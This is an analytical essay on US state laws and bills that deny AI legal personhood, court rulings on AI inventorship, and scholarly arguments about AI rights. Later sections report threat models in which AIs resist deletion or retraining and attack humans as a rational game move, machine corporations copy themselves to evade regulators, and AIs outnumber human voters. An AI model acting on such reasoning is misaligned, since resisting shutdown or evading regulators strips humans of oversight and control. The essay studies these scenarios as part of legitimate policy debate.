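Idaho's law had more to do with farming and natural resources than with AI. Its sponsor, Republican representative Tammy Nichols, wanted to stop campaigners from protecting animals and nature by winning them some of the rights people have, according to East Idaho News' *Bill would bar Idaho's lands and animals from 'personhood'*. The agriculture industry had brought the issue to Nichols's attention, according to *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, Liebman's (2026) study of the Idaho and Utah laws. Nobody was seeking such rights in Idaho, and Nichols called the bill "proactive".

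The first draft covered "animals" and "inanimate objects" without exception. Since human beings are animals and a corporation is arguably an inanimate object, the draft threatened the status of every legal person in the state. Nichols came back with a second version, the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022), which provides that "artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood", and neither shall "environmental elements". The bill also protects corporations, towns and other entities that Idaho already recognised.

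AI came up only briefly in the hearings and debates that Liebman describes. Nichols told colleagues that the owners of a planned brothel in Texas were about to give its robots workers' rights. Liebman considers this one of several misleading examples. Senator James Patrick, supporting the bill, said, "I love my tractor, I love my car, but they don't count."

A constituent suggested Utah's law. Walt Brooks, the Republican who sponsored it, said he laughed at first, but then read about personhood online and concluded that environmentalists were using it as a weapon. He cited a river in Brazil, an elephant in New York and dairy cows. Six residents spoke against the bill at its first hearing, including one representing a group that wants legal personhood for the Great Salt Lake.

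The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) provides that public bodies "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" eleven kinds of thing, including AI, atmospheric gases and astronomical objects. The ban binds courts, agencies, local governments and the legislature itself, though a later legislature could repeal it by an ordinary vote.

Unlike Idaho, Utah also defined "legal personhood", as the rights and obligations either of an individual or of "a person other than an individual" (Utah Legislature, 2024). This rules out both the human and the corporate models of AI personhood. The ban therefore applies whether people want an AI system to be a legal person purely for convenience, so that it can own property and pay for the damage it does, or because they think it deserves freedom.

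In January 2025 the Nonhuman Rights Project, a group that brings lawsuits on behalf of animals, challenged the Utah law. It argued that the legislature had violated the state constitution by ordering judges to reach particular legal conclusions. According to Liebman, a trial court dismissed the case that May because it was not a dispute the court could properly decide, leaving the constitutional argument unresolved. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still described the lawsuit as pending in June 2026, perhaps because of an appeal.

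### North Dakota and Tennessee

North Dakota's bill started as a ban much like Idaho's, but it would also have denied personhood to corporations and government bodies. The Senate Judiciary Committee proposed replacing the whole ban with a change to one definition (North Dakota Legislative Assembly, 2023). The enrolled text of *House Bill No. 1361* defines a person as an individual, an organisation or a government body, and excludes "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, an animal, or an inanimate object".

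AI mattered more here than in Idaho. The law grew out of fear that digital systems would replace human government, according to Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* (2023). Its sponsor, Republican Cole Christensen, told Bloomberg Law that AI had expanded over the previous year in ways nobody could have anticipated. ChatGPT had come out a few months before the vote.

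AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* counts all four state laws as bans. Liebman disagrees about North Dakota's, because it only governs how courts read the word "person" in the state's statutes and does not forbid anyone to grant personhood. The difference has no practical effect today, but it could matter if a judge had to decide an AI's claim under the common law, which courts develop case by case. Utah's law would forbid the judge to recognise the AI as a person, while North Dakota's apparently would not.

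Tennessee, like North Dakota, chose to exclude AI from its legal definition of "person". According to FastDemocracy's summary of the version that passed, "person" in the Tennessee Code does not include AI, an algorithm, software, hardware "or any type of machine". LegiList's *SB 837* shows that the bill originally defined "human being", "life" and "natural person" too, but the Senate removed those definitions. The law firm Orrick dates the law to April 23, 2026, although its description of the law matches the longer first draft.

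Tennessee's law was the first of the four to deal only with machines. The Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) gives the sponsors' reasons. Candidates in Wyoming and abroad had tried to run AI systems for public office, companies had appointed robots as chief executives, and people, including teenagers, had killed themselves after forming intense attachments to chatbots. Senator Mark Pody also wanted a line between machines and "God-created life". The law addresses these problems only indirectly, by changing the definition of "person". That might keep an AI off a ballot, but it doesn't prevent teenagers from becoming attached to chatbots.

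### Ohio's House Bill 469 and other bills

Ohio's House Bill 469 is much more detailed than any of the enacted laws. Thaddeus Claggett, a Republican who chairs the House technology committee, introduced it in 2025. Its provisions cover several parts of life:

- **Sentience and personhood.** The bill would class AI systems as "nonsentient entities" for every legal purpose and forbid any form of legal personhood for them.
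- **Marriage.** No AI could be the spouse or domestic partner of a human being or of another AI.
- **Company office.** No AI could serve as an officer, director or manager.
- **Property and liability.** No AI could own property or bear responsibility for harm.

An Ohio bill would set rules for AI on sentience, marriage and company office, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission, which analyses bills for the legislature. AI Frontiers describes the bill's rules on property and liability. The commission's budget analyst found that the bill would have no direct cost to the state. The bill would also impose duties on the developers, manufacturers and owners of AI systems (Meeker, 2025, *Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement*).

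Claggett gave News From The States two reasons. The first was his religious belief that human beings are made in the image of God and machines are not. The second was that courts must be able to find that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". The marriage ban attracted most of the publicity, including a Fox News story, but it would change little because nobody can marry an AI under existing law.

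The part of Ohio's bill on sentience goes further than Noble's poll, which asked voters what AI should be. The bill would settle by law whether AI can feel, a question many Americans are unsure about.

According to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469*, Claggett was the only witness at the first hearing, in October 2025, and both witnesses at the second supported the bill. By April 2026 it had not left committee. The bill will lapse when Ohio's two-year legislative session ends on December 31, 2026, unless both chambers pass it first.

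Oklahoma came closer to passing a fifth state law. House Bill 3546 would have banned personhood for AI, nature, animals and objects. Its sponsor, the Republican Cody Maynard, said AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would", as SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports. This closely matches the answer most of Noble's voters chose. Maynard also wanted to stop companies from blaming their accidents on AI. The House passed the bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, but it never reached a final vote in the Senate, which Maynard blamed on a general backlog there. BillTrack50's *HB3546* (2026) lists the bill as dead from May 14. In HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026), Maynard spoke of reintroducing some of his AI proposals in new versions.

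The other bills borrow heavily from these. The table shows where each stood in December 2026, as far as the public record allows.

| State | What the bill would do | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | Class AI as nonsentient; ban personhood, marriage, company office and property | In House committee in April 2026; lapses at the end of December unless passed |
| Missouri | Much the same as Ohio's, under the name "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act" | Introduced in 2025 and again in 2026; most likely lapsed |
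| Wisconsin | Similar to Ohio's and Missouri's | Most likely lapsed |
| South Carolina and Washington | Copy Utah's list of eleven categories | Most likely lapsed |
| Oklahoma | Ban personhood for AI, nature, animals and objects | Died in the Senate in May 2026 |
| Kentucky | Confirm that AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability | Announced in September 2026; the next regular session opens in January 2027 |

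"Most likely lapsed" is an inference from legislative calendars. The Missouri, South Carolina and Washington legislatures normally finish their even-year sessions by mid-May, and Wisconsin's usually does too. In late June 2026, The Regulatory Review described the bills in the first three states as pending, but it also listed Tennessee's bill as pending two months after that bill had become law.

These bills change little from one attempt to the next. The official summaries of the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1462* (2025) and *HB 1769* (2026) are almost word for word the same. A local vote prompted Washington's bill. In November 2024, voters in Everett approved legal rights for the Snohomish River, and three months later a Republican introduced the bill, which would deny legal status to non-human entities, including AI.

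Kentucky's proposal comes from Adrielle Camuel, a Lexington Democrat, according to James (2026) in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*. Its purpose is narrower than that of most such proposals. Buczek (2026), in *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*, describes it as a way to hold people responsible for crimes they commit using AI.

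### Stephen Thaler's machines

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, went to court over whether an AI system can be an inventor or an author. He had applied for patents on a drinks container and a flashing emergency light, naming his AI system DABUS as the only inventor. The Patent and Trademark Office refused, and in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) the federal appeals court that handles patents agreed. The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which the Supreme Court had held in an unrelated case ordinarily means a human being. Nothing in the Act suggested that Congress meant anything else. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in April 2023, so the ruling stands.

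The copyright case concerned a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. Thaler listed another of his systems, the Creativity Machine, as its author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused to register it, and in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) the appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled that an AI is not an "author" under the Copyright Act. The Act does not define the word, so the judges looked at its other provisions, which describe authors in ways that do not fit a machine. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, some of an author's rights can pass to a widow or widower, and an author has a nationality and can sign a document. In March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear this case as well.

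Each court interpreted one word in one statute, and neither had to decide whether an AI could own a bank account or bring a lawsuit. Under the Patent Act, an inventor must be an individual, which means a human being, so a corporation cannot be an inventor even though it is a legal person. For the same reason, a state that made AI systems legal persons would not make them inventors. Congress could also change either definition without changing the law on personhood.

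The rulings do not rule out patents or copyrights for people who use AI as a tool. The patent court said it was not deciding whether a human could patent an invention made with AI's help. In the copyright case, the court did not consider Thaler's argument that he was himself the author, because he raised it too late.

A lawsuit that directly raised AI personhood might not settle the question. Liebman notes that judges in animal cases have repeatedly said that extending personhood is a job for legislatures.

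### Europe's "electronic persons"

The best-known official suggestion in favour of AI personhood came from the European Parliament. In a non-binding resolution of February 16, 2017, it asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to study several ways of handling damage by robots. One was to give the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons" in the long run, so that they could be responsible for making good the damage they cause. The reason for this option was practical and did not depend on whether robots can feel.

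In 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics wrote an open letter to the European Commission opposing legal personhood for robots. They said the idea rested on an exaggerated view of what robots could do. They also argued that giving robots the legal status of human beings would give them rights such as dignity and citizenship, in conflict with human rights. They objected to the corporate model as well, because it would still require human beings to represent and direct the robots.

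The Commission never proposed electronic persons, and in October 2020 the Parliament changed course, saying in a resolution on liability that AI systems did not need legal personality. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on the companies that make and use AI. Alexander and colleagues observe that more recent official documents tend to warn against treating AI as human. They cite a United Nations advisory body's concern about "fake friends".

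In 2017, Saudi Arabia announced at a technology conference that it had made a humanoid robot named Sophia a citizen. The government never published any document confirming the robot's citizenship, and Liebman thinks the announcement was probably a publicity stunt.

### "Super Intelligence" and talk of machine rights

On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the order left the legal definition of AI unchanged. A week after the order, Kyrylenko (2026) asked in the headline of *From AI to "Super Intelligence"*, an article in the conservative magazine The New American, whether machine rights would be next.

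Changing the name to "Super Intelligence" in agency documents does not give AI legal personhood or any new rights, because the software is the same. The order also does not change the wording of state laws, which still exclude "artificial intelligence". The new name could affect future polls, though, because it sounds less like a tool than "AI" does. A pollster who adopted it might get a somewhat smaller majority for the "tool" answer.

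### The laws beside the poll

The four states with laws against AI personhood have only about 4% of the American population. If the poll is roughly right about voters, far more people oppose legal rights for AI than live under a law that denies them. The lack of such laws in the other 46 states is little evidence of disagreement, because AI is not a legal person there either and legislators have had no pressing need to act. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, an Effective Altruism Forum post summarising a study of bills against AI personhood, counts twelve states where legislators have introduced them since 2022 and reports almost no organised opposition.

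In Idaho and Utah the votes divided sharply by party. Liebman counts 162 Republican votes for the two laws and 5 against, while Democrats voted 34 to 3 against them. The total of 165 supporters seems to be eight too high, because the final votes in the four chambers add up to only 157 in favour, but this hardly changes the party split. The votes don't show that Democrats wanted rights for AI, because both bills also covered rivers and animals, and the opponents whose testimony Liebman describes talked about nature or about the oddity of letting corporations be persons but nothing else.

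The votes in 2026 looked more bipartisan. Tennessee's House has 24 Democrats, yet only two members voted against a bill that dealt with machines alone. In Oklahoma's House, at least a dozen Democrats must have voted for Maynard's bill, and one of them, Amanda Clinton, sponsored it. That bill also covered nature and animals, so its subject alone cannot explain the agreement. AI had become a much bigger concern by then. The Tennessee Senate may be an exception, since its six votes against match the number of Democrats in the chamber. Overall, the recent votes fit the polls in which both parties want humans to control AI, and they make it more likely that the parties also agreed on Noble's question.

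Public opinion played little visible part in these decisions. All four laws predate the June 2026 poll, so their sponsors could not have cited it. Maynard said that "People are concerned about AI", but cited no survey. The only poll in Liebman's account of the hearings was evidence against the bill. A graduate student told the Utah committee that 60% of the state's residents at least somewhat supported protecting the Great Salt Lake through rights of nature, but the committee approved the bill by a wide margin.

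In Utah, Senator Michael Kennedy answered the bill's opponents by saying the legislature could give the Great Salt Lake a right to function as a lake without giving it the rights of a person. Somebody who takes the same view of AI would oppose personhood and still be open to some legal protection. Noble's question did not include a similar distinction between personhood and more limited protection.

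## The arguments for and against AI personhood

Scholars who argue for AI personhood make either a moral case, based on what an AI deserves, or a practical case, based on what is useful to people. An objection to one case often does not apply to the other.

Solum (1992), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, used thought experiments to explore the arguments for and against AI personhood when the question was "only theoretical". One concerned a trustee, someone who manages property for another person's benefit. *From Deep Blue to Deep Learning*, a later law-review article, describes it as asking what the law might require before an AI could do this job independently. In Solum's scenario, a program advises a human trustee and gradually comes to make nearly every decision, until somebody setting up a trust sees no point in paying the human. Critics might object that an AI could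 not make good the losses if it mismanaged the money, and Solum answered that it could carry insurance. They might also doubt its judgment in unforeseen situations, and whether that doubt is justified depends on what the AI can do.

In Solum's other scenario, an AI seeks constitutional rights for its own sake. The usual objection is that it would lack something essential, such as a soul, consciousness, feelings or free will. Solum replied that people would have good reason to treat an AI as a person if it behaved like one and researchers found that the processes behind its behaviour resembled those of a human mind.

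### The moral case

The moral argument has three premises:

1. If a being's life can go well or badly for it, its interests count for their own sake.
2. The law should recognise a being as a person if it has such interests and can govern its own conduct.
3. Some AI system, now or in the future, meets both conditions.

Some supporters of AI personhood argue that the law should recognise an AI system as a person if it meets certain criteria. They rarely apply this argument to today's chatbots. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, name sentience and self-governance as the usual criteria and judge that current language models do not meet them.

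The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and the physicist Anthony Aguirre, president of FLI, set a higher bar for personhood in *The Rights Monster* (2026). They argue that human beings have their special legal status because each is a lasting subject of experiences, some of them very good or very bad. An AI would therefore need a unified consciousness that lasts over time and includes strong pleasure or suffering. Hoel and Aguirre do not rule out artificial consciousness, but they think the architecture of current neural networks makes it unlikely. They argue that even if current networks were conscious, they would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, partly because the leading systems increasingly work as swarms.

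This last point is the strongest part of their moral case. A company can run thousands of copies of one model at once, and many conversations leave no memory for the next one, so it is hard to say whether the model, the copy or the conversation would hold a right to life. But the objection is stronger against personhood than against moral consideration. If a conversation could contain real agony, the agony would matter even if it lasted ten minutes and nobody remembered it.

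In *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (2024), Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale reject the third premise, arguing that machines are not the kind of thing to which anyone can grant or deny rights. On this view, no discovery about a future AI would change the answer. Hoel and Aguirre disagree on that point. They want to judge each kind of system by its properties, and they think it wrong to exclude a machine merely for being made of silicon.

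McCarthy's column argues against AI rights by comparing a language model to a library in which computers do the indexing. Asking it a question is like looking up a word, except that the index returns whole paragraphs assembled by rules drawn from human writing. The result sounds like a person, but McCarthy considers it only an echo of the people who wrote the original words. On this view, a chatbot's statements about pain are not evidence that it feels any.

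That narrow conclusion is sound, because a program trained on human descriptions of suffering could produce convincing ones whether or not it suffered. The library comparison is weaker. McCarthy accepts that AI can solve problems that puzzled mathematicians for decades, and no index could have contained those answers. The AI must be doing more than looking things up, though this need not involve feeling.

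McCarthy was responding to Anthropic's announcement that from November 2026 users could no longer subject its chatbot, Claude, to sustained and needless cruelty. This is a company's rule for its customers, and Claude could not go to court to enforce it, but McCarthy's column describes it as giving the machine human rights. Christopher Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, was also more tentative than the column's tone suggests. He told the Vatican that the company had found internal states that work like joy, fear and grief, and added, "I don't know what that means".

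Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, considers AI systems that might or might not be persons, and treating them either way risks a terrible mistake. Suppose a rescuer can save only one human or a computer running two such systems from a fire. Saving the computer could mean letting a human die for two objects, while saving the human could mean letting two persons die.

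Schwitzgebel has proposed that developers avoid the problem by making only AIs whose moral status is clear. Hoel and Aguirre, on the opposite side of the debate, similarly recommend "qualiaphobic" networks, designed to have as little capacity for consciousness as possible. The majorities in the AIMS survey who would ban sentient AI would presumably approve of both proposals.

### Rights as a way to avoid conflict

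*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), by a law professor and a philosopher, makes the most developed practical case for AI rights. It argues that some rights for AI would make people safer, whatever AI deserves. The argument concerns future systems that match or exceed people at most economically valuable work, plan strategically, and have goals that differ at least partly from their owners'. Existing law lets an owner delete or retrain such a system at will. A capable AI would foresee this and have reason to resist, and people who foresaw the resistance would have reason to act first.

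Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between "humans" and "AIs". To attack means to try to disempower the other side permanently, which for humans includes switching the AIs off or changing their goals. The numbers show how much each side gets of what it wants, with the AIs' result first.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

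If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by staying peaceful. If humans leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. The AIs therefore do better by attacking whatever humans do, and the same reasoning applies to humans. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given each 3,000, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

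Threatening the AIs with punishment would not help, because they already expect people to shut them down. Protective rights, such as a right not to be deleted, would not reliably help either. Salib and Goldstein suppose that such rights move 1,500 from humans to AIs when the AIs obey and humans exploit them, which changes the result in the bottom-left cell from 0 / 5,000 to 1,500 / 3,500. The AIs then prefer obeying (1,500) to fighting (1,000), and humans prefer exploiting them (3,500) to leaving them alone (3,000). The resulting peace is fragile, because the AIs must receive more than 1,000 and humans must keep more than 3,000, which is possible only if the prize for a one-sided attack exceeds 4,000. The AIs would also have reason to doubt the promise, since humans would gain by breaking it.

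Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries. In their example, a seller and a buyer each get a payoff of 1 if they do nothing and 3 if they trade. Without a court, either could cheat and get 5 while the other gets nothing, so no sensible person would trade. If courts enforce contracts, cheating brings only 2, so both sides keep their word. An AI might supply a vaccine formula in return for computing time.

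Each side gains 3 from every trade and can trade repeatedly, while a successful attack wins 5,000 but ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001.

| | Humans attack | Humans keep trading |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs keep trading | 0 / 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Peaceful trade is now the best result for both sides, but mutual attack is also stable, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting the rights early, before AIs are dangerous, to show that humans intend to cooperate.

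The model omits discounting, the usual assumption that a later gain is worth less than an immediate one. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more trades. With their numbers, though, even endless trade may not be enough. If each trade is worth a fraction d of the one before, an endless series is worth 3 / (1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. If d is 0.999, the whole series is worth 3,000, and attacking is worth more. The problem shrinks if humans and AIs make billions of trades, as Salib and Goldstein expect, because the trades would then be very close together in time. They also stress that their figures are illustrative.

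Whether people would have anything to sell is a harder question. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the idea in economics that hiring someone can be worthwhile even if you are better at the job. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in work, so she hires an accountant for $300. An AI might likewise pay humans to maintain its servers so that it could use its scarce computer chips for something it valued more. This argument fails if people also need the scarce resource. An AI short of energy would do better to take the power supply and let humans "starve in the dark", as Salib and Goldstein put it.

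The rights would also make AIs richer and perhaps more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein accept this and would attach duties, such as keeping records for regulators and not spending money on weapons. They would not give AIs any general right to privacy, to copy themselves or to improve their own abilities. They concede that none of these rights would make a difference for an AI powerful enough to defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself.

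The evidence that trade brings peace comes from humans. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings may not apply to AIs, which could potentially copy themselves or think a thousand times faster than humans. The model is best read as showing that rights could reduce conflict under certain conditions, and nobody yet knows whether those conditions will hold.

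### Granting personhood in parts

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, makes a more modest practical case. It starts from the premise that personhood is a status societies confer, often to solve a particular problem, rather than a fact to be discovered. It argues that because personhood consists of separate rights and responsibilities, a society can give an AI only those that solve the problem at hand.

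Suppose an AI agent trades online and nobody can identify its owner. A legislature could require the agent to register, hold a deposit and pay claims from that deposit, without giving it the right to vote, speak freely or refuse deletion. The legislature would not first have to decide whether the agent was conscious.

The theory resembles Kurki's account of personhood as a bundle and has the same practical limit, since some pieces are of little use alone. Critics also doubt that lawmakers could grant a few pieces and then stop. In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, a report for the Institute for Family Studies, Ehrett (2026) notes that law develops by analogy and that a lawyer could use corporations' existing rights to argue for AI personhood.

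### AI persons as shields from liability

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant answered the practical case for AI personhood in 2017, the year the European Parliament proposed "electronic persons". A legal person normally pays for the harm it does, but an AI person might own very little and would be hard to punish in any way that mattered to it. The people who built or used it could then blame the AI and keep their own money. Anyone it injured would be worse off than under a law that held those people liable from the start. Bryson and colleagues thought this danger outweighed any moral interests that AI personhood might protect, which they considered highly doubtful.

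An economic version of the argument appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), which reproduces the abstract of a paper by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank. Creating an AI person would cost almost nothing, so an owner could divide one business among many of them. Suppose a company with $10 million runs delivery robots, and one of them causes $2 million in injuries. The victims can collect the full amount. If the owner had divided the business among 100 AI persons with $100,000 each, the victims could collect only $100,000.

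Many of these persons would also run on the same model, so a single defect could cause harm through all of them at once. Zucca argues that the developer is best placed to prevent this but bears only a small share of the cost under current rules. Ordinary capital requirements would not solve the problem. Insurance regulators require a firm to be able to survive 99.5% of outcomes. A disaster rarer than one in 200 falls outside that standard, so the firm gains almost nothing by preventing it.

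But Zucca does not conclude that AI personhood is unworkable. The law could add together the debts of all the AI persons under one owner's control, hold developers liable for defects in their models, and make them keep enough capital to pay. Under those rules, an AI person would protect its owner much less. Arbel and colleagues address part of the same problem by proposing that human owners can be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

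Companies already look for ways to avoid responsibility for what their chatbots say. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) describes how Character.AI asked a federal court to dismiss a lawsuit over the death of a fourteen-year-old boy. The company argued that users had a free-speech right to receive the chatbot's words, and that product-liability law did not apply because it offered a service. In May 2025, the judge accepted neither argument. OpenAI has made a similar free-speech argument in another case. Neither company needed AI personhood to make these arguments, but both would have a motive to use it if it existed.

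A legislature can also directly prevent defendants from shifting blame to an AI. Under a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI cannot escape a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. The law makes someone answer for the damage without making the AI a person, which weakens the argument that personhood is needed to fill a gap in responsibility. There could still be a gap if an AI agent operated with no identifiable human behind it.

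### Companies run by machines and the loss of control

Hoel and Aguirre's main practical worry is that an AI could acquire most of a corporation's rights by running an ordinary company, without anyone declaring the AI a person. They call such a company a machine corporation. Markovic reports in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (2026) that a draft Delaware bill that would let AI agents manage companies has cleared a legislative subcommittee, and that President Javier Milei of Argentina proposed a new category of non-human corporation in June 2026. State bans on AI personhood would offer little protection, because the company, not the AI, would be the legal person.

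A machine corporation that broke the law would face a fine or dissolution, but nobody would go to prison. Suppose an illegal scheme earns $1 million and carries a one-in-ten chance of a $5 million fine. The expected fine is $500,000, so the scheme is profitable on average. A human manager would also face a one-in-ten chance of prison. Hoel and Aguirre imagine thousands of machine corporations registered in the Marshall Islands. When regulators pursue one, the others challenge the regulators in court, take over the target's assets and set up new companies to hold them.

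Salib and Goldstein would reply that an AI with property has something to lose, so fines can deter it. That depends on what the AI keeps after a penalty. A large fine hurts an AI that has lasting goals and cannot easily move its money, but it is only a business expense for one that can abandon a company and continue through a copy. Salib and Goldstein would not let AIs copy themselves freely, which suggests that they see this danger. Hoel and Aguirre would instead require a known person to be genuinely in charge of every company and answer for its conduct. Markovic reports that they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to fill that role in name only.

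Hoel (2026) argues in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* that rights exist to free their holders from other people's control, so giving them to AI means giving up control of AI. Voting is the clearest example, because AIs could copy themselves until they outnumbered human voters. Hoel expects even limited rights to lead towards full ones, since AIs are easier than companies to mistake for people and can argue on their own behalf.

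None of the narrower proposals would give AI a vote, so the example of voting does not count against them. The history of corporations gives the slippery-slope argument mixed support. American companies gained constitutional rights well beyond owning property and making contracts, including the right to spend money on elections, and an AI in charge of a company could use that right. But centuries of corporate personhood have not given companies the vote or the legal status of human beings. An AI that could argue for its own rights in every household might well gain more than companies have.

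McCarthy shares the concern about control and cites Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who has warned that people may be unable to control a system that believes it is conscious and has rights. McCarthy fears that a machine trained on human talk of rights and self-defence might act it out with real weapons, without understanding any of it. This argument does not depend on whether AI can feel. McCarthy agrees with Salib and Goldstein that AI is dangerous because of its behaviour, but reaches the opposite conclusion about rights.

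Alexander and Simon deny that rights and control conflict in the way these critics suppose. The law already limits people's rights in order to protect others, for example by detaining a dangerous suspect, as long as it follows a fair procedure. They argue that American law could treat an AI similarly, even one it recognised as a natural person. The authorities could suspend the system and store its weights and current state to restart it later. Permanently deleting it would be much harder to justify.

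They add that an AI with rights might cooperate with a shutdown that an AI facing deletion would resist. This is plausible but untested, and it assumes that people could still stop a system that did not cooperate. The argument does show that one law can include both AI rights and a mandatory off switch. It is less reassuring to people who want owners to be able to delete an AI for any reason.

### What the 77% adds to the argument

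The finding that 77% of US voters rejected legal personhood for AI is much better suited to being a reason for a democratic legislature to act than to being evidence about whether anyone can wrong an AI.

Under the practical case for personhood, lawmakers would create AI persons to benefit the public, so it matters a great deal whether the public wants them. A legislature that knows most voters want AI to remain a tool has good reason to demand strong arguments before it lets AI systems own property or run companies without human control. But voters are better at judging what the law should achieve than how to achieve it. They know whether they want a human to answer for the damage an AI causes. Few can judge whether Zucca's rules would ensure that, and a poll cannot settle whether trade would keep the peace.

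Opinion counts for much less in the moral case. Whether an AI can suffer depends on what is happening inside it, whatever the majority believes. Widespread belief would still be useful evidence if people had a reliable way to judge. Most people can tell when a dog is in pain, because they have long experience of animals and a dog does not learn to yelp from written descriptions of pain. With a chatbot they have mainly its words, and McCarthy's point about echoes applies to everyone. The words do not prove that the chatbot has feelings or that it lacks them. In any case, Noble's question did not ask whether AI can feel.

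Basic rights exist partly to protect those whom the majority would prefer not to protect, which is also a reason not to let a majority settle the moral case alone. The poll cannot establish whether any AI qualifies as a person in the moral sense. If some AI did qualify, its unpopularity would be no argument against it, whereas if none does, the majority wrongs nobody by keeping AI as property.

Voters who chose "tool controlled by humans" rejected some of the proposals fairly clearly and had never heard of others. The table is based on a literal reading of their answer, including the word "always".

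| Proposal | Discussed by | What choosing "tool" implies | What the question did not mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like personhood for an AI that can feel and govern itself | Alexander and Simon | Rejection | That the AI could feel, or would have an off switch |
| Contract, property and injury claims for AIs themselves | Salib and Goldstein | Rejection | That these rights might make people safer |
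| A company with no human in control | Hoel and Aguirre, who oppose it | Rejection of the lack of control | Companies |
| A company that humans own and AI runs | Arbel and colleagues | Unclear, because the owners can shut the AI down | Companies, or who pays for harm |
| An AI trustee | Solum | Unclear, because it would act for someone else's benefit | Legal powers without rights for the AI's own sake |
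| Selected duties and powers | Leibo and colleagues | Rejection only where the selection includes rights or ends human control | Legal duties for AI |

The "tool" answer contradicts Salib and Goldstein's proposal most directly, because the proposal's purpose is to let AIs pursue their own goals and bargain with people as independent parties. Yet its supporters and the voters may both want to keep people safe. Some voters might change their minds if they accepted that owning AIs would lead to conflict. Others would conclude that nobody should build an AI that people have to bargain with.

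Public opposition could also undermine this proposal, which depends on AIs believing that humans will honour their rights for a long time. A government that granted those rights against the wishes of 77% of voters would face constant pressure to repeal them, and a strategic AI could learn this from the polls. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to give people a selfish reason to keep the bargain, but voters would have to notice those gains and credit them to AI rights before the next election.
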